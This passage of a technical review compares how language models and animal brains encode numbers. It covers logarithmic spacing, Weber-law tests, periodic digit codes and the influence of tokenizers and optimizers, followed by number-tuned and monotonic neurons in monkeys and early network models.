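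Zhu and colleagues gave two Llama 2 models and Mistral 7B 9,000 addition problems with numbers of 2 to 10 digits. Because the numbers covered such a wide range, the linear probes predicted log₂ n instead of n. They did so with a high R², and small neural networks did no better as probes. "Linearly" in their paper's title therefore means that a weighted sum of activations gives the logarithm, not that the numbers are evenly spaced. *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* (2026) also trains its linear probes on log₂ n.

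So the two studies are compatible. Cacioli reconciles them by pointing out that a smooth logarithmic curve looks straight over short intervals, but this explanation isn't needed, given what Zhu and colleagues measured. The logarithm also explains why their probes could have a high R² and still recover fewer than half the numbers to within 1%. On their scale, which runs from about 3 to 33, a 1% error is only 0.014. A probe that was typically off by 7% would have an R² of about 0.9999 but come within 1% only about one time in nine.

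### Comparing quantities

Under Weber's law, the smallest difference a person can detect is a fixed fraction of the quantity. For numbers, this Weber fraction is usually 0.10 to 0.25 in people. Representing numbers on a logarithmic line with equal noise at every point would produce the law, so Cacioli tested whether the models' errors depend on the ratio between the numbers compared. In the main test, the numbers were written in different formats, as in asking whether "three dozen" or "twenty-eight" is larger.

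| Model | Accuracy | Estimated Weber fraction | Better predictor of errors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3 8B | 78.5% | 0.20 | Ratio |
| Mistral 7B | 74.8% | 0.53 | Absolute difference |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 83.9% | 0.18 | Ratio |

Llama's and Qwen's Weber fractions appear to match people's, but the estimates are imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for Llama runs from 0.04 to 0.36, and Qwen's extends to 1.53. Llama's accuracy also rose too slowly to fit a noisy logarithmic line. It was 75.2% when one number was 5% larger than the other and 89.2% when it was three times as large. With a Weber fraction of 0.20, such a line would give about 57% in the first case and almost 100% in the second. Many of Llama's errors must therefore have other causes, such as misreading the expression.

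A model could space numbers logarithmically and still fail to compare quantities. Llama and Mistral both scored at chance on durations and distances, which also required converting between units. When asked which of two ordinary numerals was larger, Llama and Qwen got 99.9% right, while Mistral favored one answer position and got 50%. Before instruction tuning, Llama spaced numbers as logarithmically as it did afterward but scored 50% on the main test, so it acquires the spacing before it learns to answer such questions.

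### Changing the logarithmic direction

Cacioli also tested whether the models use the logarithmic arrangement. He used a linear probe for log n to find a direction, changed the activations along it in 200 comparison prompts, and measured how much the probability of the answer moved. In Llama's layer 5, where the logarithmic pattern is modest, the probability moved by 0.028, about four times as much as for random directions. In layer 23, where the pattern is clearest, the effect was only 1.2 times that of random directions. In Mistral, this ratio fell less, from 2.9 in layer 13 to 2.3 in layer 22.

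Cacioli concludes that the late layers arrange numbers clearly but don't use that arrangement for the comparison. But a probe with 4,096 weights can fit 26 numbers perfectly in many ways, so the direction it finds is uncertain. Also, if the activations for different values lie along a curve, a straight shift can move them off it, and the later layers may not respond to the result as they would to a different number.

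The layer at which researchers intervene could also matter. Zhu and colleagues replaced activations in Mistral 7B while it added numbers. Before layer 14, changes at the numbers' own positions had a large effect on the answer, but after layer 20 only changes at the last position did. By then, attention seems to have moved the information there. When they instead added their probe's direction for the answer in layers 14 to 19, at the last position and each newly generated token, the answer became larger in 73% of cases. So a late layer can use a number at one position even if changing that number at another position has no effect.

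### Whether variability grows with the number

In animals, estimates of a quantity become more variable in proportion to its size. Cacioli (2026), in *Same Geometry, Opposite Noise*, looked for this growth in the vectors from the first study by measuring how far each number's five sentence vectors lay from their average. In both versions of Llama and in Mistral, this spread shrank slightly as the number n increased, roughly as n to the power −0.03 to −0.05. Along the first principal component it shrank faster, with exponents from −0.09 to −0.21.

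Cacioli interprets this as the opposite of the pattern in animals, but the comparison depends on the units. Animals' errors are measured in the quantity itself, while the models' spread is measured in activation space, where large numbers are closer together. On a logarithmic line, the same spread in position corresponds to an error ten times as large at 100 as at 10. If the spread shrinks as n^−0.19, as it does along the first component in the tuned Llama, the error in the number itself still grows as n^0.81. So the activations might give estimates whose variability grows almost as fast as it does in animals.

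The spread across five fixed sentences also reflects context more than noise. After Cacioli subtracted each sentence's average effect, the overall exponents were between −0.005 and −0.009, so the spread was nearly constant. It tended to be larger for more common numbers (its rank correlation with frequency was about 0.84), perhaps because they occur in more varied contexts.

### Why logarithmic spacing fits both codes

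Both place and magnitude codes can be logarithmic. In a logarithmic place code, the bumps have equal widths on a logarithmic axis, so on an ordinary number line they widen in proportion to the value. If a bump at 10 covers 8 to 12, the bump at 100 covers 80 to 120. The character-count features in Claude 3.5 Haiku also widen at higher counts. In a logarithmic staircase magnitude code, the units switch on at evenly spaced points on the logarithmic axis. The table gives the distance between two numbers in each code, as a fraction of the distance between 1 and 1,000.

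| Ratio of the two numbers | Straight logarithmic line | Staircase | Wide bumps | Narrow bumps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.32 | 0.16 | 0.29 |
| 10 | 0.33 | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| 100 | 0.67 | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.99 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The wide bumps have a width s equal to a factor of ten, and the narrow ones a factor of about three. In all four codes, the distance between two numbers depends only on their ratio and grows with it. A rank correlation uses only the order of the distances, so without noise every column would have a correlation of 1 with logarithmic spacing. Cacioli's correlations of 0.93 to 0.96 therefore can't distinguish a place code from a magnitude code. The R² values depend on the shape of the curve, but Cacioli did not fit a place code for comparison.

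The distances could reveal the narrow bumps, which make them level off and violate the inequality for codes whose units only rise or fall. The wide bumps satisfy this inequality throughout the range from 1 to 1,000, so detecting them would require testing larger numbers or measuring the tuning curves of single units.

In efficient coding theory, how often values occur doesn't favor either a place code or a magnitude code. Ganguli and Simoncelli find the most efficient code both for bump-shaped units, which encode by place, and for units whose response only rises, which encode by magnitude. When the goal is to maximize information, the density of units follows the frequency of the values in both cases. *Neural and perceptual signatures of efficient sensory coding* (Ganguli and Simoncelli, 2016) compares the rule for bump-shaped units with data on five properties of sounds and images, such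 as pitch and orientation. The rule predicts more cells and narrower tuning for common values, and it explains 40 to 69% of the variation in tuning width for the four properties for which data on it were available.

Their theory does distinguish the two codes by how much activity they require. In a magnitude code, each unit's response only rises with the quantity, so the unit stays active for every larger value. If total activity is limited, the precision of a place code, measured by Fisher information, grows as N² with the number of units N, while that of a magnitude code grows only as N. A limit on activity would therefore favor a place code when there are many units, however often each number occurs. Cacioli notes that transformers have no comparable metabolic limit.

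Wu and colleagues derive a monotone code from number frequencies, but only because their calculation allows just one coordinate, which rules out a place code. They say the calculation doesn't predict how single neurons are tuned. In their audit, bell-shaped tuning was common among the best-tuned units in Llama and Mistral but rare in Qwen, whereas Cacioli found logarithmic spacing in all three families. The two studies used different model versions and number ranges, but comparing them gives no evidence that the spacing determines the tuning.

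### Separating frequency from other causes

Cacioli observed the frequencies without changing them, so something else in the text could cause the spacing. One control rules out the possibility that words end up close together just because their frequencies are similar. The distances between 26 nouns, matched to the numbers in frequency, followed the nouns' meanings (correlations of 0.41 to 0.66) and had little relation to their frequency (0.04 to 0.17).

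There is also weak evidence against a general benefit of frequency. *Revealing the Numeracy Gap* (2025) compared how well text embedding models handle common and rare numbers and found no consistent advantage for the common ones. However, it inferred frequency from the length of each number's embedding instead of counting occurrences.

Co-occurrence is a more serious alternative explanation. The matrix M* in Karkada and colleagues' theory corrects for how common each word is. If 12 and 15 appear together as often, relative to chance, as 120 and 150 do, the theory predicts logarithmic spacing even if all numbers are equally common. To separate the two explanations, researchers could generate texts with the same M* but different number frequencies, train matching models on each, and compare the spacing and tuning curves.

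## Number tokens, digits and addition

Logarithmic spacing describes only how a model encodes a number's size. To write out sums, a model also has to get every digit right, and language models encode digits with periodic codes that repeat every 10, 5 or 2 numbers. The best-controlled evidence on where these codes come from is an April 2026 study by Fu and colleagues, who changed the text, architecture, optimizer and tokenizer one at a time.

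### Circles for digits

When the numbers 0 to 99 go around a circle once (a period of 100), neighboring numbers are only 3.6° apart. With a period of 10 they are 36° apart, and with a period of 2 they are on opposite sides. Circles with long periods therefore give the rough size of a number, while those with short periods separate it from its neighbors.

Zhou and colleagues tested this division by removing waves from a GPT-2 XL model they had fine-tuned on addition, which got 99.7% of its sums right before the removal. Removing the slow waves from the outputs of its neurons cut accuracy to 36%, and the wrong answers were off by amounts such as 10, 50 or 100. Removing the fast waves from the outputs of its attention heads cut accuracy to 78%, and the wrong answers were off by less than 6.

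Single neurons can have periodic tuning curves too. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found 28 neurons in layer 18 of Llama 3.1 8B whose average activity repeats as the sum increases, with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. Deleting these neurons, about 0.2% of the layer, cut accuracy on addition from 95% to 24%. Deleting only the two with a period of 2 moved probability from the right answer to its immediate neighbors. The tuning curves of these neurons are neither bell-shaped nor monotone, so a search for straight or single-humped curves, like the one Wu and colleagues ran on 17 models, would tend to miss them.

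Models also have a separate circle for each digit of a longer number. Levy and Geva (2024), in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, trained probes on numbers up to 2,000 in Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. Llama has a token for every number from 0 to 999, while Mistral has one token per digit. The probes got every digit right for 91% of held-out numbers in Llama and 92% in Mistral. In most other bases, their accuracy was at most 20%. Llama's result is more surprising because the model receives a number like 480 as a single token, which doesn't show its digits.

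Levy and Geva then moved one digit halfway around its circle in Llama's layer 3, so that 375 should become 325. The model produced exactly the intended output in 10 to 15% of cases and came close in about half. So the model uses these circles, but probably not only them.

Many model families share the periodic code. Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers*, compared the number embeddings of eight models from the Llama 3, OLMo 2 and Phi 4 families and found the same 63 strongest waves in all of them. The figure of 63 depends partly on the method, since they chose the largest number that gave perfect agreement. All eight models also have a single token for each number up to 999, so the comparison does not test other ways of tokenizing numbers. However, *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers*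 (2025) reports that the embeddings of OLMo 2 32B deviate from the pattern.

### Spikes and readable digits

To look for periodic structure, Fu and colleagues treat the embeddings of the numbers 0 to 999 as a sequence and compute how strongly each wave runs through it:

F(ν) = (1/√N) · Σ e(n) · exp(−2πiνn)

Here e(n) is the embedding of n, N is 1,000, and ν is the number of cycles per step, so ν = 0.1 means a period of 10. The squared length of F(ν) is the wave's power, and a spike is a frequency with much more power than its neighbors.

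The number embeddings of every pretrained system examined, from classical word embeddings to the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-V3, have spikes at periods of 2, 5 and 10. But replacing each embedding with a single figure, the number's frequency in the training text, produces the same spikes. Writers presumably use round numbers more often than the numbers next to them, so the frequencies rise every ten numbers. A spike therefore doesn't show that a model has learned anything about digits beyond how common each number is.

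A stricter test is whether a linear probe can read the last digit of numbers that were not in its training set. Fu and colleagues report the result as Cohen's κ, which sets guessing to 0 and perfect accuracy to 100%. For remainders after division by T, it is

κ = (accuracy − 1/T) / (1 − 1/T)

The last digit is the remainder for T = 10, so a κ of 85.4% corresponds to an accuracy of 86.9%.

Averaging the embeddings of all numbers with the same last digit gives ten averages. Their mean squared distance from the overall average equals the total power of the waves that repeat every ten numbers, divided by N, so a spike in the spectrum at one of these waves shows that the ten averages differ. A probe also needs each number's embedding to be close to the average for its last digit, at least in the directions that separate the digits, and the spectrum doesn't show whether it is.

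Fu and colleagues prove that the two can come apart completely, using numbers on a line. Write n as r + 10m, where r is the last digit and m is the rest, so that 487 has r = 7 and m = 48. Then place it at

e(n) = A·r + B·m

The table shows five numbers for A = 5 and three values of B.

| n | B = 0.03 | B = 31 | B = 50 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 7 | 35 | 35 | 35 |
| 487 | 36.44 | 1,523 | 2,435 |
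| 488 | 41.44 | 1,528 | 2,440 |
| 490 | 1.47 | 1,519 | 2,450 |
| 997 | 37.97 | 3,104 | 4,985 |

With B = 0.03, all numbers ending in 7 lie between 35 and 38, and those ending in 8 lie between 40 and 43, so a linear probe can separate them perfectly. With B = 31, numbers with different last digits are mixed along the whole line, and the probe's accuracy is little better than chance. Yet the power at a period of 10 is exactly the same, and it is still 2.6 times that of the neighboring waves.

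When B = 50, the formula reduces to e(n) = 5n, which is a straight magnitude code. The power at a period of 10 is again unchanged, but the neighboring waves are now just as strong, so the spike disappears. A linear probe can't read the last digit from such a code, even though the position on the line determines that digit.

The construction works only if both terms lie along the same axis. Fu and colleagues describe A and B as independent axes in their plain-language account, but if they were independent, a linear probe could ignore the second term, however large it was.

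### Which features of the text matter

In their text experiments, Fu and colleagues trained the same transformer on the same 10 billion tokens of educational web pages, using Llama 3's tokenizer. They then repeated the training with different parts of the information removed.

| Change to the training | κ for the last digit |
| --- | --- |
| None | 85.4% |
| At most eight numbers visible at once | 77.2% |
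| Windows of 64 tokens | 72.0% |
| At most two numbers visible at once | 53.0% |
| Windows of 8 tokens | 51.7% |
| One number visible at once | 45.0% |
| Windows of 2 tokens | 40.6% |
| Numbers swapped between texts | 28.8% |
| Every number resampled by its frequency | About 0 |

The spikes at 2, 5 and 10 remained in every case.

The researchers blocked attention across a boundary halfway between each number and the next, which left one number per sequence without editing the text. The probe still reached a κ of 45.0%, or an accuracy of about 50%, so the words around a number carry a good deal of information about its last digit. Similarly, the circle of months remained when researchers erased the co-occurrences between months, because other words were seasonal.

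The swap instead replaced the numbers in each text with a run of numbers from other documents, in their original order. This kept the sequences of numbers realistic but broke their link to the surrounding words, and κ fell to 28.8%. Since the swapped numbers also create misleading pairings with words, this figure may understate how much the model could learn from sequences of numbers alone. Neither source of information alone comes close to 85.4%.

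Resampling destroyed both, so a resampled model can learn only how common each number is. That is enough to produce a spike but not to separate the ten digits. When Fu and colleagues later fine-tuned the original and resampled models on sums of six- and nine-digit numbers, the original learned faster. This is consistent with readable digits helping with addition, but the resampled model had also missed everything else that a model can learn about numbers from text.

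A probe can have a low κ even when the information is present. In the original model, κ is 85.4% for the last digit but only 63.5% for the remainder after division by 5. The last digit determines that remainder, so converting the last-digit probe's predictions would give a κ of at least 83.6% for the remainder. The remainder probe does worse because it has to group 2 with 7, 3 with 8 and so on, and the model doesn't necessarily place those digits together.

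### Architecture and optimizer

The architecture can matter as much as the text. Fu and colleagues compared the transformer with two modern recurrent networks, Gated DeltaNet and Mamba-2, and an older one, the LSTM. They trained all but the LSTM with each of two optimizers, AdamW and Muon.

| Architecture | κ with Muon | κ with AdamW |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Transformer | 85.4% | 72.1% |
| Gated DeltaNet | 77.8% | 69.7% |
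| Mamba-2 | 76.7% | 80.1% |
| LSTM | – | About 0 |

The LSTM has more power at a period of 10 than the transformer does, but the last digit can't be read from its embeddings. Among numbers with the same last digit, the embeddings vary far more in some directions than in others, with the largest variance 8,569 times the smallest. This variation obscures the differences between digits.

Adding residual connections, which pass each layer's input on unchanged alongside its output, helped the LSTM, while reducing it from 12 layers to 4 didn't. With residual connections, the ratio of variances fell to 1,048 and κ rose to 39% for the last digit and 85% for odd versus even. The lack of these connections therefore explains much of the LSTM's failure, but not the whole gap between it and the transformer.

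No optimizer is best for every architecture. In the transformer, changing the optimizer moved κ by 13 points with the same text, tokenizer and architecture. When two published models differ by that much, we can't attribute the difference to their tokenizers without knowing how each model was trained.

### Sums that span several tokens

According to *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026), the tokenizers of Qwen models and early versions of Llama have one token per digit, while those of newer versions of Llama and OpenAI's latest open models have a token for every number of up to three digits.

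Fu and colleagues tested the effect of number tokens on transformers that learned only addition, starting from random weights. In one task, the numbers had up to nine digits, in tokens of three. For a six-digit example, take 123456 + 654321:

[123][456] + [654][321] = [777][777]

The right-hand tokens give 456 + 321 = 777 and the left-hand ones give 123 + 654 = 777, with nothing to carry. If we change the second number to 654821, the right-hand tokens add up to 1,277, which doesn't fit in one token. The model has to write 277 and carry 1, so the left-hand token becomes 123 + 654 + 1 = 778. For every position i,

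c_i = (a_i + b_i + carry) mod 1000

where "mod 1000" means the remainder after division by 1,000.

On a line, the model would have to detect that the sum has passed 999 and subtract 1,000. A circle with a period of 10 needs no such correction. On that circle, 456 lies at 6 × 36° = 216° and 821 lies at 36°. Adding the angles gives 252°, the position of 7, which is the last digit of both 1,277 and 277. A period of 3 would fail, because 1,277 leaves a remainder of 2 and 277 leaves a remainder of 1.

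With both optimizers, the models developed sharp spikes at 2, 5 and 10, and κ was nearly perfect for all three. The effect appears in the embeddings partly because these models use the same vectors to represent a number as input and to score it as a possible output, so what a model has to output directly shapes how it represents input numbers.

### One token per number

In the other task, both numbers and their sum were at most 999, so each was a single token and no sum wrapped around. The results depended on the optimizer and the random seed. With Muon, spikes appeared at frequencies unrelated to 2, 5 or 10, and κ stayed near zero. With AdamW, one run suddenly began to solve new sums after 1.5 to 2 billion tokens of training. The other run never did, and it didn't learn all its training examples.

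This comparison changes more than the tokenizer. There are only about 500,000 such sums, each of which appeared roughly 1,000 times in training, and a model may have unreadable digits simply because it fails to learn addition. Fu and colleagues therefore ran a closer comparison, using six-digit addition for both tokenizers. With three-digit tokens, the model again developed the spikes and readable digits, but with tokens of up to six digits it developed neither. The larger vocabulary still has about a thousand times as many number tokens, so each one appears far less often in training.

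A model can learn to add fairly well using only slow waves. Zhou and colleagues trained GPT-2 XL from scratch on single-token addition, and it got 94.4% of new sums right this way. When it was wrong, it was often off by one. We would expect this from a network that encodes only a number's size. But slow waves fit a place code with wide bumps equally well, and Zhou and colleagues didn't test which code the model had.

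They also found that the periodic code makes addition easier to learn. The much smaller GPT-2 Small reached only 54% accuracy when it learned everything from scratch. With fixed number embeddings from a model pretrained on text, it reached 100% in all five runs.

### Bases 10, 15 and 16

If the periods come from how numbers wrap around, changing the base should change the periods. Fu and colleagues trained models on six-digit addition in three bases.

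| Base | Remainders that a linear probe can read |
| --- | --- |
| 10 | 2, 5 and 10 |
| 15 | 3, 5 and 15 |
| 16 | None |

They explain the pattern with the Chinese remainder theorem. In base 10, 7 is the only digit that is odd and leaves a remainder of 2 after division by 5. A model can therefore solve two small problems, with periods of 2 and 5, instead of one larger problem. Base 15 splits into 3 and 5 in the same way, but base 16 has no such split because 2 is the only prime factor of 16.

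The base-16 result is a problem for the simpler explanation that wrapping around forces a model to learn these periods. In base 16, as in base 10, whether a sum is odd depends only on whether the two inputs are odd, so a period of 2 would be just as valid. Wrapping also permits any other wave that completes a whole number of cycles over 1,000 numbers. A wave with seven cycles, for example, has a period of about 143, and a linear probe couldn't read the last digit from it. The base-16 model had spikes at irregular frequencies, so it may have a periodic code that tests for small remainders can't detect.

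### Input tokens and output tokens

A tokenizer determines both what a model reads and what it has to write. Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2026), in *When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision*, separated the two by training small transformers on three-digit addition with every combination of digit tokens and whole-number tokens for input and output. The digits were in reverse order so that the model could compute each one before the next. They then used linear probes to look for the digits of the answer at the equals sign, just before the model starts to write.

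| Input | Output | Sums correct | Digits of the answer readable at the equals sign |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Digits | Digits | 100% | Units |
| Whole numbers | Digits | 98.6% | Units |
| Digits | Whole numbers | 98.9% | All three |
| Whole numbers | Whole numbers | 85.3% | All three, units less clearly |

The difference came from the output tokens. A model that writes one digit at a time computes only the next digit, whether it reads numbers as digits or as whole numbers. In the usual writing order, though, the first digit can depend on carries from later ones, and the models that wrote digits in that order also encoded some of the later digits. Probe accuracy for the second digit rose from 11% to 29% with digit inputs and from 12% to 69% with whole-number inputs.

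A model that writes the units first may therefore have no code for the size of the sum at the equals sign, either by place or by magnitude, so studies that look for one there may not find it. A model that writes the whole number at once must have computed the full sum by that point.

In these experiments, whole-number outputs made all three digits readable, whereas the digits were mostly unreadable in the single-token models that Fu and colleagues trained. The two results are compatible because Baeumel and colleagues probed the answer inside their most accurate models, while Fu and colleagues probed the embeddings of the number tokens. Readable digits also don't imply circles. A probe that had seen each answer in training could also read all three digits if the model used a separate direction for each possible answer, which is a place code with the narrowest bumps.

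### Periodic codes alongside place and magnitude codes

The probes for remainders can't be used to distinguish a place code from a magnitude code, because both fail the test unless they have a periodic component. We have already seen this for the straight line. In a place code with overlapping bumps, a held-out number most resembles its neighbors, which have different last digits, so the probe tends to output a neighbor's last digit. A high κ shows that the model has a periodic code in addition to whatever code it uses for size.

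For remainders after division by 7, Fu and colleagues' probe of the pretrained GPT-2 XL did worse than chance, with a κ of −12.8%, or an accuracy of about 3% when guessing would give 14%. A probe that assigns each held-out number to the class of a near neighbor would almost always be wrong, because no two numbers within six steps of each other share a remainder. If the numbers lay on a straight line, the probe would score about 14%. The low score therefore hints at a curve or a staircase with many dimensions, but it doesn't show whether its units have peaks.

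Periodic codes can also partly represent magnitude. Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced a number's vector in the model GPT-J with simplified versions and measured how well each one restored the model's preference for the right sum. The full vector scored 8.34, their line with four circles scored 7.21, and the circles without the line scored 6.83. The line adds little because the circle with a period of 100 goes around only once between 0 and 99, so it gives the size of each number. A smooth polynomial curve with as many terms as the line and circles scored only 3.09.

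Digit codes represent the size of larger numbers in a way that resembles a place code. A unit that responds when the hundreds digit is 4 is active from 400 to 499, so its response curve is a wide bump with a flat top. When Levy and Geva asked Llama 3 8B to compare numbers that differed in one digit, it was right 94% of the time for units, 97% for tens and 92% for hundreds. If the model relied only on a magnitude code, it should have been most accurate on the hundreds.

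A model that reads numbers digit by digit can still encode their size. *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* reports that in Mistral 7B, which reads numbers this way, a linear probe predicted the logarithm of a number with an R² above 0.998 in artificial prompts and an R² of 0.51 for numbers in scientific papers.

Changes in the number of tokens do not explain every irregularity in how models space numbers. *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States* (2026) found similar warping between 9 and 10 in several model families, although 10 is a single token in Llama 3 and two digit tokens in Gemma 2 and Qwen2.5. In GPT-J, the first principal component jumps at 100, even though 99 and 100 are both single tokens. The number of written digits seems to affect the encoding even when the number of tokens stays the same.

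Differences in neuron tuning across model families don't follow the tokenizer either. Wu and colleagues found that bell-shaped neurons were common in Mistral models and rare in Qwen models, but Baeumel and colleagues list both Mistral and Qwen 2 as models that split numbers into digits. Digit tokens alone therefore can't explain why Qwen has so few bell-shaped neurons near the top of the ranking, though they might matter in combination with the training data.

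No equally controlled study has yet measured the width of tuning curves, or tested whether they are monotone, in models that differ only in their tokenizer. The controlled evidence is narrow even for periodic codes, because Fu and colleagues used the Llama 3 tokenizer for all the models they trained on ordinary text.

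## Number neurons in brains and early network models

Neuroscientists call a place code a *labeled-line code*, because each neuron acts like a wire labeled with one number. They call a magnitude code a *summation code*. They have found neurons of both kinds in animals, and their models suggest how a brain could build a place code from a magnitude code.

### Neurons that prefer one number

In *Representation of the Quantity of Visual Items in the Primate Prefrontal Cortex*, Nieder, Freedman and Miller (2002) trained monkeys to judge whether successive displays contained the same number of items. Many neurons in the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, responded most to a particular number, whatever the displays looked like.

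*Representation of Number in the Brain* (Nieder and Dehaene, 2009) describes the task, in which a monkey saw one to five dots for 0.8 seconds, remembered the number for a second, and released a lever when a display with the same number appeared. On trials where the monkey made a mistake, neurons responded more weakly than usual to their preferred numbers. The tuning curves are symmetric only on a logarithmic axis, so they are wider for larger numbers. In later recordings with up to 30 items, some neurons preferred 6 or 20, well inside the range.

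Similar neurons occur in the ventral intraparietal area (VIP), deep in a fold toward the back of the brain. *Topographic numerosity maps cover subitizing and estimation ranges* reports six regions of human cortex where groups of neurons responded most strongly to particular numbers, both when participants saw 1 to 7 items and when they saw 1 to 64.

### Neurons that rise or fall with number

The main evidence for a magnitude code comes from a neighboring region, the lateral intraparietal area (LIP). Roitman, Brannon and Platt (2007), in *Monotonic Coding of Numerosity in Macaque Lateral Intraparietal Area*, recorded 57 neurons there in two monkeys. The monkeys only had to move their eyes to a target, not judge number. Before they moved their eyes, an array of 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 dots appeared for 0.4 seconds in the neuron's receptive field, the part of the scene to which it responds.

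In each block of trials, one number of dots was the standard and signaled a reward of 0.10 ml of fluid, while the other numbers signaled 0.15 ml. The researchers changed the standard between blocks so that they could separate the effect of number from that of reward.

The activity of 35 neurons depended on the number of dots, and in 34 of these it made no difference which number was the standard. Thirty of the 35 responded most to either 2 or 32 dots. If their preferences had been spread evenly over the five numbers, we would expect only 14. In a separate regression, activity rose with number in 14 neurons and fell in 17. From 2 to 32 dots, the average change was about 22 spikes per second in the rising group and 20 in the falling group. Differences in dot size, density or total area did not explain these changes.

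Neurons that encode number by place could look like neurons that encode it by magnitude if their peaks fell outside the tested range. But a place code for 2 to 32 items should also include many neurons that peak within that range, and few of the neurons studied did.

The recordings from LIP differ from the earlier ones in task and number range as well as in brain area. Roitman and colleagues note that an earlier study of monkeys matching numbers had also recorded from LIP. Only 10 of the 77 LIP neurons in that study responded to number, and they were tuned to particular numbers. The study placed the dots near the center of gaze, while LIP neurons usually respond to stimuli in the periphery, so it may have missed most of the neurons whose firing rises or falls with number.

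### How a sum becomes a preference for 4

In an early model by Meck and Church (1983), the brain adds one pulse to a store for every item, so the total grows with number. The network of Dehaene and Changeux (1993), in *Development of elementary numerical abilities*, instead processes all the items at once. As Nieder and Dehaene describe it, the network works in four steps:

1. A simulated retina registers the items.
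2. A map of locations gives each item the same amount of activity, whatever its size.
3. Summation units add up the activity in the whole map. Each has a different threshold, so more of them switch on as the number grows.
4. Number units receive excitation from some summation units and inhibition from others, so each responds only to a limited range of totals.

A simplified version shows how this produces a preference for 4. Suppose each item contributes one unit of activity, and summation unit S_k switches on when the total reaches k. The number unit for 4 is excited by S₄ and inhibited by S₅:

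N₄ = S₄ − S₅

| Items | S₄ | S₅ | N₄ | N₄ with gradual thresholds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.04 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.22 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.46 |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.22 |
| 6 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.04 |

For the last column, each summation unit switches on gradually, following

S_k(n) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2(n − k + ½)))

The resulting bump overlaps with those for 3 and 5. If each threshold is twice the one before, the sharp version of the unit for 4 responds to 4 through 7 items, and the next unit responds to 8 through 15. The bumps then widen in proportion to the number, much like the tuning curves in monkeys.

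The summation layer is a staircase magnitude code, and subtracting neighboring units turns it into a place code. This conversion depends on the thresholds. If every summation unit's activity rose in proportion to the number, any weighted sum of the units would also be a straight line, so no combination of excitation and inhibition could produce a peak.

Dehaene and Changeux built these stages into their network by design. Verguts and Fias (2004) instead trained a network to produce number-tuned outputs, and summation units developed on their own in its middle layer. Nieder and Dehaene report that when the input consisted of summation units, tuned units developed at the output without target answers. The first result shows that summation is a convenient intermediate step in producing a place code, but not that a network would develop a place code on its own, because the training required one.

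### Networks that learned from images

Stoianov and Zorzi (2012) removed that requirement. They trained a network only to model pictures of groups of objects, without labels for the number of objects. *An emergentist perspective on the origin of number sense* (Zorzi and Testolin, 2018) reports that the activity of units in the deepest layer rose or fell with the number of objects, largely regardless of the objects' appearance, and that a readout from these units could estimate number about as well as adults do.

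This looks like strong evidence that a magnitude code comes first, but the researchers had searched for number units with a regression that detects only rising and falling responses. When Zorzi and Testolin built a similar network and also looked for number preferences, they found both kinds of unit in the same layer:

| Units found | Before learning | After learning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rising or falling with number | 23 | 62 |
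| Preferring a particular number | 108 | 135 |

Before learning, the connections into this layer were random, although the layer below already had simple spot-detecting filters. The tuned units therefore needed neither training on number nor a separate summation layer that had learned to count. However, the two counts may overlap, because the second row includes units that prefer the smallest or largest number tested.

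A magnitude code also emerged when the task rewarded choosing the larger quantity. Zorzi and Testolin describe a simulation by Hope and colleagues (2010) in which 200 agents searched a grid for food. The agents' networks evolved through selection for collecting food quickly, and the best agents reliably chose the larger of two amounts. The activity of units in their networks rose or fell with the amount of food. The input made this code easy to produce because it already represented each amount with that number of active units.

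### Tuned neurons without number training

Number-tuned neurons also appear in monkeys that haven't been trained to match numbers, which suggests that the training doesn't create them. Viswanathan and Nieder (2013), in *Neuronal correlates of a visual "sense of number"*, recorded from monkeys that had learned to judge the color of dots but not their number. Neurons in both VIP and the prefrontal cortex responded most to particular numbers, and those in VIP began to encode number earlier than those in the prefrontal cortex.

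Chen and Verguts argue that number neurons could be magnitude neurons with noisy responses. For each area, they simulated 50 neurons whose responses rise with number and 50 whose responses fall, with more noise in VIP than in the prefrontal cortex. They then classified each neuron by the number from 1 to 5 that produced its largest response. Without noise, the falling neurons would all prefer 1 and the rising neurons would all prefer 5. With noise, some appear to prefer 2, 3 or 4, and averaging the responses of neurons with the same apparent preference produces a curve that peaks at that number.

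The effect can be large because the simulated curves flatten at higher numbers. If the curves use natural logarithms, a neuron whose response rises with number responds on average only about 2 units more to 5 than to 4, while the noise in VIP has a standard deviation of 4. A single response to 4 then exceeds a single response to 5 about 36% of the time. The simulation also reproduced the finding that most neurons in the untrained monkeys preferred 1 or 5.

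Choosing each neuron's preferred number from half the trials and plotting its tuning curve from the other half would remove bumps caused by noise alone.

*Magnitude Codes for Cross-Modal Working Memory in the Primate Frontal Association Cortex* (Nieder, 2017) cites later work in which number training made prefrontal neurons more selective but did not change the type of code. Studies of birds suggest that training also affects how many neurons respond to number. *Categorical Representation of Numerosity in the Pigeon Entopallium* (Wu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) reports that about 12% of neurons in a high-level brain area encoded number in crows that were judging color and about 11% did in untrained chicks, compared with 18 to 24% in crows trained on number. These percentages are only roughly comparable because the studies used different tasks and selection rules.

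### Explanations for having both codes

Roitman and colleagues suggest that the two kinds of neuron belong to successive stages, as in the models, with LIP supplying the sums from which VIP and the prefrontal cortex derive particular numbers. Nieder and Dehaene note that LIP and VIP are directly connected, which is consistent with this order. They also point out that an LIP neuron counts only the items in its own receptive field, so some later area has to combine the counts.

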